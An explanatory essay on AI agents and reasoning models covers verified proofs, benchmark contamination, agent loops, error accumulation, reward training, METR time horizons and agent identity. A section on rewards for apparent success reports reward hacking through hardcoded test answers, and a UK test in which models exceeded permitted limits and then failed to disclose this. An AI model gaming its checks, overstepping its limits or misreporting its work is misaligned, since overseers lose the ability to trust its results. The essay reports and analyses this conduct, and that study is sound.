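Both proofs have versions in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant, but Lean's verdict doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is or who seems to have written it. The proofs show genuine competence at a very high level, and the answer could not have been copied from the training text, because nobody had found it.

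### Does easy checking explain the difference?

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks. The same model got 15% of the way to the human training method and scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so the gap between these results doesn't come simply from using better models for mathematics.

Easy checking is a plausible explanation, because it makes an unreliable agent useful. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts. In 500 independent attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, and a program like Lean can pick it out. Without a checker, someone would have 500 convincing proofs, about 495 of them wrong. Easy checking also simplifies training a model by reward.

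*ARC-AGI-3* gives a more complete version of this explanation, arguing that current reasoning models can automate a field if the base model knows enough about it and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well. Kirgis and colleagues' questions don't meet the second, because experts made the final judgement and no program could have.

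Epoch AI's task fits less well. The models could get feedback by using a training method and measuring the improvement, and they still fell far short. But each measurement took an experiment that cost money, while Lean can reject a bad step almost for free. An agent that can afford only a limited number of experiments has to choose good ones, which is a large part of being a good researcher.

Checking can't be the whole explanation, though. The factors of a huge number are easy to check but very hard to find. The ARC-AGI-3 games already gave exact feedback in March 2026, when every model scored under 1%. The models' later success also raises a problem for the first condition. The designers had tried to make games where knowledge from the training text wouldn't help, and wrote that even the latest models had limited ability in new domains. Within months, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions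 than people. Either the models needed less knowledge of a domain than the designers thought, or games of this kind were no longer as new.

The proofs and the studies were also reported differently. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues set a task and reported what happened, whereas a company that releases a proof is reporting a success. The proof of VP ≠ VNP therefore shows that AI can do original mathematics of the highest difficulty, but not how many similar problems the system failed to solve or how likely it is to solve the next one.

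### How can anyone know that a task is new?

Outsiders can seldom search a model's training data, so they usually judge novelty indirectly. This is hardest for tests that have been public for a long time. SWE-bench consists of real problems from public software projects, and many of these problems have public solutions. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) asks whether models have learned to solve these problems or memorized them. It cites OpenAI's explanation of why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures the coding ability of the best models. Other researchers have built versions that keep adding recent problems, which reduces the chance that a model has seen the solution, but the kind of work is just as familiar.

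Keeping a test private is not enough either. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, a developer could have a model generate and solve puzzles similar to the public examples, use a program to keep the correct solutions, train the model on them, and repeat until little in the private puzzles is new to it. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Anyone can play 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games online, so a developer could do the same with them. The rise from under 1% to 100% is real progress on the games, but the scores don't show how much of it would carry over to other kinds of unfamiliar environments.

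ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not proof of general intelligence. It points out that the games have definite goals and always respond to an action in the same way, unlike much of the real world.

Showing that an answer is new is easier than showing that a task is new. Specialists had been looking for a proof of VP ≠ VNP for more than four decades, so somebody would very probably have noticed if one were already online. But a new proof can still rely on known techniques and published work on the same problem, as human proofs normally do, so its novelty may lie in how it combines them.

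Models trained only on old text could help separate these possibilities. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether such a model can arrive at inventions later than its training text, such as Alan Turing's 1936 description of a universal computing machine. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model with knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. People could check the model's work against the known answers, which a carefully filtered model would not have read. But today's models of this kind can barely write one line of Python, and any later text that leaked into the training data would invalidate the test.

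With current models, a task can quickly stop being new. When Epoch AI gave its problem to two more recent models, they already knew about the human training method. They did better than the first two models but still did not fully solve the task.

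## What do real feedback and further training add?

Unlike characters in a story, the agents that beat the ARC-AGI-3 games had a program that carried out their actions and returned the real results. Their developers had also trained them further on tasks with checkable answers. Feedback lets an agent find out that it has made a mistake, and further training changes how often it makes mistakes and how it responds to them.

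### When a command fails

Suppose someone wants to know how much a company spent on travel in March. In a story, a model could write that Priya opened a file called "expenses", added up the travel costs and got £3,200. If the company had no such file, nothing in the story would reveal it. In an agent loop, the same job might go like this (an invented example):

1. The model writes a command that adds up the amounts in "expenses". The program runs it, gets an error message saying that no such file exists, and adds the message to the model's text.
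2. The model writes a command that lists the files in the folder. The real list includes "travel_2026".
3. The model writes a command that adds up the amounts in that file. The result is £48,210.
4. The model writes a command that shows the first few rows. They have dates in January, so the total covers more than March.
5. The model repeats the sum for March only, gets £3,940 and reports it.

The error message conditions the model's continuation, as any other change to the text would. Once the text shows that the file does not exist, the continuation is likely to have Priya look for the right file and unlikely to have her announce a total. Base models have learned from many forum posts in which programmers paste an error message and work out what caused it. The loop gives the model a fact that it could not have worked out from the request, but does not improve its skill with spreadsheets.

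The missing file was easy to catch because the command could not run. Step 3 produced no error, so a model that skipped step 4 would have reported £48,210, which is a correct sum from a real file but the answer to a different question. Feedback therefore helps only with mistakes that have a visible effect, and only if the model looks for that effect and responds to it.

### The first loops

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) described the pattern that many agent loops still follow. The model alternates between a written thought, an action and an observation, as in Hugging Face's weather lesson. They let Google's PaLM model search Wikipedia and asked it questions that required facts from more than one article. It got 27.4% right, slightly less than the 29.4% it got by reasoning without searching.

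The two methods failed in different ways, though. In a sample of wrong answers, invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without the search and none of the failures with it. Some runs with the search failed because it returned useless results or because the model repeated the same thoughts and actions. The score rose to 35.1% when the model searched first and used plain reasoning only if the search found no answer.

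In 2023, Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 set its own subtasks and work through them with little supervision. It became very popular, but users found that it often got stuck in loops. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared a version of AutoGPT with their own agent, also called Voyager, in the video game Minecraft. Both agents used GPT-4. Voyager wrote short programs to control its character, revised them when the game returned an error, and saved the ones that worked for later use. It made iron tools after an average of 21 rounds of prompting, while AutoGPT needed 135. Only Voyager made diamond tools, in one run out of three.

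Voyager used a second copy of GPT-4 to judge whether each task was complete, and removing this check cut the number of different items the agent discovered by 73%. Even with the check, Voyager sometimes set itself the task of making a copper sword, which a character in a story could do but Voyager could not, because Minecraft had no copper swords at the time.

### How errors add up

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and cannot be repaired, its chance of completing 100 steps correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

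If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, it can take ln 0.5 / ln p steps before its chance of overall success falls to one half. That is 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%, so an improvement that looks trivial on one step can make much longer tasks possible. Sinha and colleagues, who planted errors in models' running totals, chose the title "The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" for this reason.

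Repairing mistakes raises an agent's chance of finishing a task in the same way as making fewer. Suppose the agent that errs on 1% of steps notices and repairs nine out of ten errors before they do damage. Only 0.1% of steps then go wrong for good, so its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it repairs only half of its errors, its chance is 61%.

An agent can also damage correct work by trying to fix it. If the agent above did this on 0.5% of steps, its chance of success would drop from 90% to about 55%. Some actions, such as paying a refund to the wrong customer, are hard to undo. A model may also make more mistakes when its earlier ones are in its context. This would make long tasks harder than in the calculation above, which treats errors as independent, unless further training has made the model less sensitive to its mistakes.

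### Training by reward

Predicting text does not directly teach a model to correct its work, because the most likely continuation may be someone else's mistake. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training by reward on checkable tasks in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The model writes an attempt at a problem, and a program either compares the final answer with the known one or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The program gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training adjusts the model to increase its average reward over all the problems, rather than to predict text.

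In one common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and the tokens in the failed ones less probable. Nobody has to show the model a solution, and a successful attempt is reinforced even if no person would have written it that way.

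If all eight attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. This method can therefore make a model solve a problem more often only if the model already solves it sometimes. Training by reward may do no more than bring out skill the model already had.

### New skill, or the same skill more often?

Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing pass@1, a model's success rate on a single try, with pass@k, its chance of at least one success in k tries. A model that fails to solve a problem in hundreds of tries probably lacks the ability, while a single success shows that it has some chance of solving the problem.

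On a single try, the trained models beat the models they started from, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the starting models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 tries. The pattern also appeared in programming and in questions about images, although the starting models in those tests already had some post-training.

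An invented example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one try. It solves about five on a single try and almost all of them given 256 tries. After training, it has a 90% chance on 70 of the problems and no chance on the other 30. It now solves about 63 on a single try but never more than 70, no matter how many tries it gets. Someone who needs one answer would much prefer the trained model, but someone with a program that can pick out a right answer from 256 might prefer the base model.

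A right answer in maths can be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues also read the working. They checked 25 of the hardest school-level problems that the base model had solved and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. The solutions written by trained models were also already fairly probable for the base models. They concluded that the training they studied had made models find good solutions more efficiently without giving them new ways to reason. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, could add new ways to reason.

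Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted a try as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model on competition maths even after many tries. However, another language model judged the reasoning and could have made mistakes.

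Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more kinds of problem. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every try. But the starting model had already trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, so it was not a base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, or planned progression of problems, can also take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. This is plausible because easier problems can give the training early successes that a hard one does not.

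The dispute depends partly on what counts as one skill. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a million tries, so it would almost certainly fail every try in a test of 1,024 and appear unable to do the task. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it will complete the task 82% of the time. Training has then created a new ability if the skill is the whole task, but has only made existing abilities reliable if each step is a separate skill.

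The evidence from Yue and colleagues is therefore strongest for short problems and relatively brief training. They expected larger-scale training and repeated interaction with an environment to do more, and current agents have had both. Making a skill dependable can be as valuable to a user as creating it. Such an improvement also fits the earlier account of characters, because a model that used to write a muddled student one time in five can learn to write the careful physicist nearly every time.

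### Reasoning correctly and acting otherwise

An agent can also work out the right action and then take a different one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using Google's Gemma 2 models. In one task, a model repeatedly chose between levers that gave rewards at different, unknown rates. To do well, it had to try unfamiliar levers as well as pull the one with the best rewards so far.

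Schmied and colleagues told the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to choose levers using a standard rule that adds a bonus to each lever's average payout. The bonus is larger for levers that the player has rarely tried. The model's written reasoning was correct 87% of the time. But when its reasoning was correct, it chose the lever with the highest total only 21% of the time, and the lever that had paid best so far 58% of the time. They call this the *knowing-doing gap*. Gemini 1.5 Pro did something similar when it wrote that it should measure its blocks again and then didn't.

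They then used reinforcement learning to train smaller Gemma models on the models' own reasoning and actions. After training, the models explored more and earned higher rewards. The smallest tried about 12% more of the levers. In tic-tac-toe, its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, with a win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The reward depended on the move the model made, so reasoning was rewarded only when it led to a good move.

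Training reduced the problem without removing it, and even the trained models explored too little. The models were small and are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. But the results are a good reason to judge an agent by what it does, even when its written plan is right.

### How dependable agents are now

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers record how long skilled people take to complete each task. They then fit a curve to an agent's results and find the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%, which is the agent's *time horizon*. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent can run, since agents are usually several times faster than people when they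 succeed.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results for November 2026, when public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

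An agent that fails half of the time needs close supervision, and the figures fall sharply for higher success rates. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. A forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's 80% horizon for the same model as only 25 minutes. METR's curve has roughly the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for GPT-5 give a b of about 0.8. Extending the curve gives a rough idea of what a requirement of 99% would mean. The last column applies the same b to a model with a horizon of 27 hours:

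| Success required | GPT-5 | 27-hour model, if its curve has the same shape |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | About 5 hours |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | About 6 minutes |

Only the first two figures for GPT-5 and the 27 hours come from METR. The 99% row is particularly doubtful. METR does not report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the curve tends to make 80% horizons too short and 50% horizons too long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, a pattern that a single smooth curve does not show.

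METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as those at lower rates. If they all doubled every 3.6 months and the curve kept the shape in the table, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about nine months after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would reach it about two and a half years after the 50% horizon.

Success also varies between tasks of the same length, as it did on the repeated business tasks. Among tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Accumulating errors can't fully explain this, because they would affect tasks of similar length and number of steps in much the same way.

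### From test tasks to daily work

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear instructions and results that a program can check, whereas daily work is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents needed no further help to complete research tasks that its staff had given them. In October 2026, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. It also notes that the mix of tasks changed, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

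According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model.

OpenAI's agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, compared with 27 hours in METR's tests. The difference is larger at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with an estimate of METR's result at 80% success, 26.7 hours, extrapolated from other benchmark scores. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the figure for Google's, which implies that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

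This is a serious reason not to use test results to forecast performance at work, but the two kinds of hour are not equivalent. METR times people who are new to a project, while an experienced researcher might do the same job much faster. Some tasks at a company may also be impossible. The 26.7-hour figure is also an extrapolation, and any error in it would change the ratios.

METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of relying on a program's score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by reward is hardest to apply to work like this because no program can reliably identify which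 attempts deserve the reward.

### Rewards for apparent success

Training on a checkable task can still reward the wrong solution. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts any list, and the checker tries it on three lists. A program that merely stores the three sorted lists will pass, because the checker judges only the results, as a reader might judge a character by how the story turns out. It earns the same reward as a real sorting program, so training makes both kinds of solution more probable.

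Every model that the UK's AI Security Institute tested for cheating took forbidden shortcuts, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The agents had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a computer system, and actions outside the permitted limits counted as cheating. In 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%. Even an agent that cheated on only 1% of its tasks would have about a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks.

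CyberScoop reports that more capable models were not more likely to cheat, and that researchers suspect training methods are the cause instead. The models also failed to mention that they had cheated. When a user challenged them, they said less than half the time that breaking the rules was wrong. An agent's closing message is therefore poor evidence that it earned its result fairly. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for cheating before it calculates a time horizon.

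A log of an agent's tool use can expose an invented action, such as Claudius's meeting with security, but it may not expose cheating. An agent that stores the expected answers in its program has still written a program that passes the tests, so somebody has to try it on a new list to find out that it does not work.

### Is a trained agent still a character?

An agent that issues real refunds still relies on text to know what its job is, what it has already done and what it has promised, even if it may no longer seem like a character in a text. In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that such agents lack the stable identity that people expect of an agent. They set four conditions for such an identity: an observer must be able to tell the agent apart from its surroundings, it must remain the same agent during a session, it must remain the same agent between sessions, and it must not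 contradict itself.

They think language models make these conditions hard to meet. A model keeps no record between calls, its output is partly random, small changes in wording can change what it does, and it learns about the world only through text. Adding the conversation history helps, but the agent's continuity then depends on whoever stores, shortens or edits that history. An external memory is also more text for the model to read. If two agents used the same model and shared part of a memory, it would be unclear where one ended and the other began. Tool use leaves a log, but the same instruction could lead to a different action next time.

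*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that text about an agent's identity competes with instructions, questions and documents for influence on the model. A rule can be present in the text and have no effect. In a long task, an agent might agree at the start never to delete customer records, then delete a record hundreds of steps later because a summary left the rule out or the model gave it too little weight.

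Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that people forget things and contradict themselves too. They reply that a person persists however anyone describes her, and a company persists because of the law, while an agent built on a language model depends on its description. Another objection is that identity doesn't matter if the agent does its job. They accept that this may be true for low-risk work, but think the problem could be serious for complex, high-stakes tasks. They agree that its size is largely an empirical question.

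The second objection is strong when applied to competence. If a refund reaches the right customer, it doesn't matter whether the same agent began and finished the job. A real environment can also supply some of the continuity the model lacks. An agent that has lost track of its work can read the files it wrote earlier, much as a mechanic taking over a half-finished repair can look at the car.

Perrier and Bennett also suggest that a more stable agent would have to be less versatile. The repeated business tasks described at the start seem to point the other way, since Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate and also by far the most tasks that it completed on every attempt. These results don't refute the suggestion, because consistency at a task is only part of identity and the comparison was between different models. Perrier and Bennett want researchers to measure an agent's stability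 before and during its use, and *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) proposes ways to do so.

A trained agent's identity therefore still seems to be written. Under the persona selection model, even the Assistant is a character refined by post-training, and a few lines about a shop were enough to turn it into Claudius. A trained agent's skill seems to depend less on its character than a base model's would, since most of the assistants told to be a four-year-old could still answer doctoral-level science questions.
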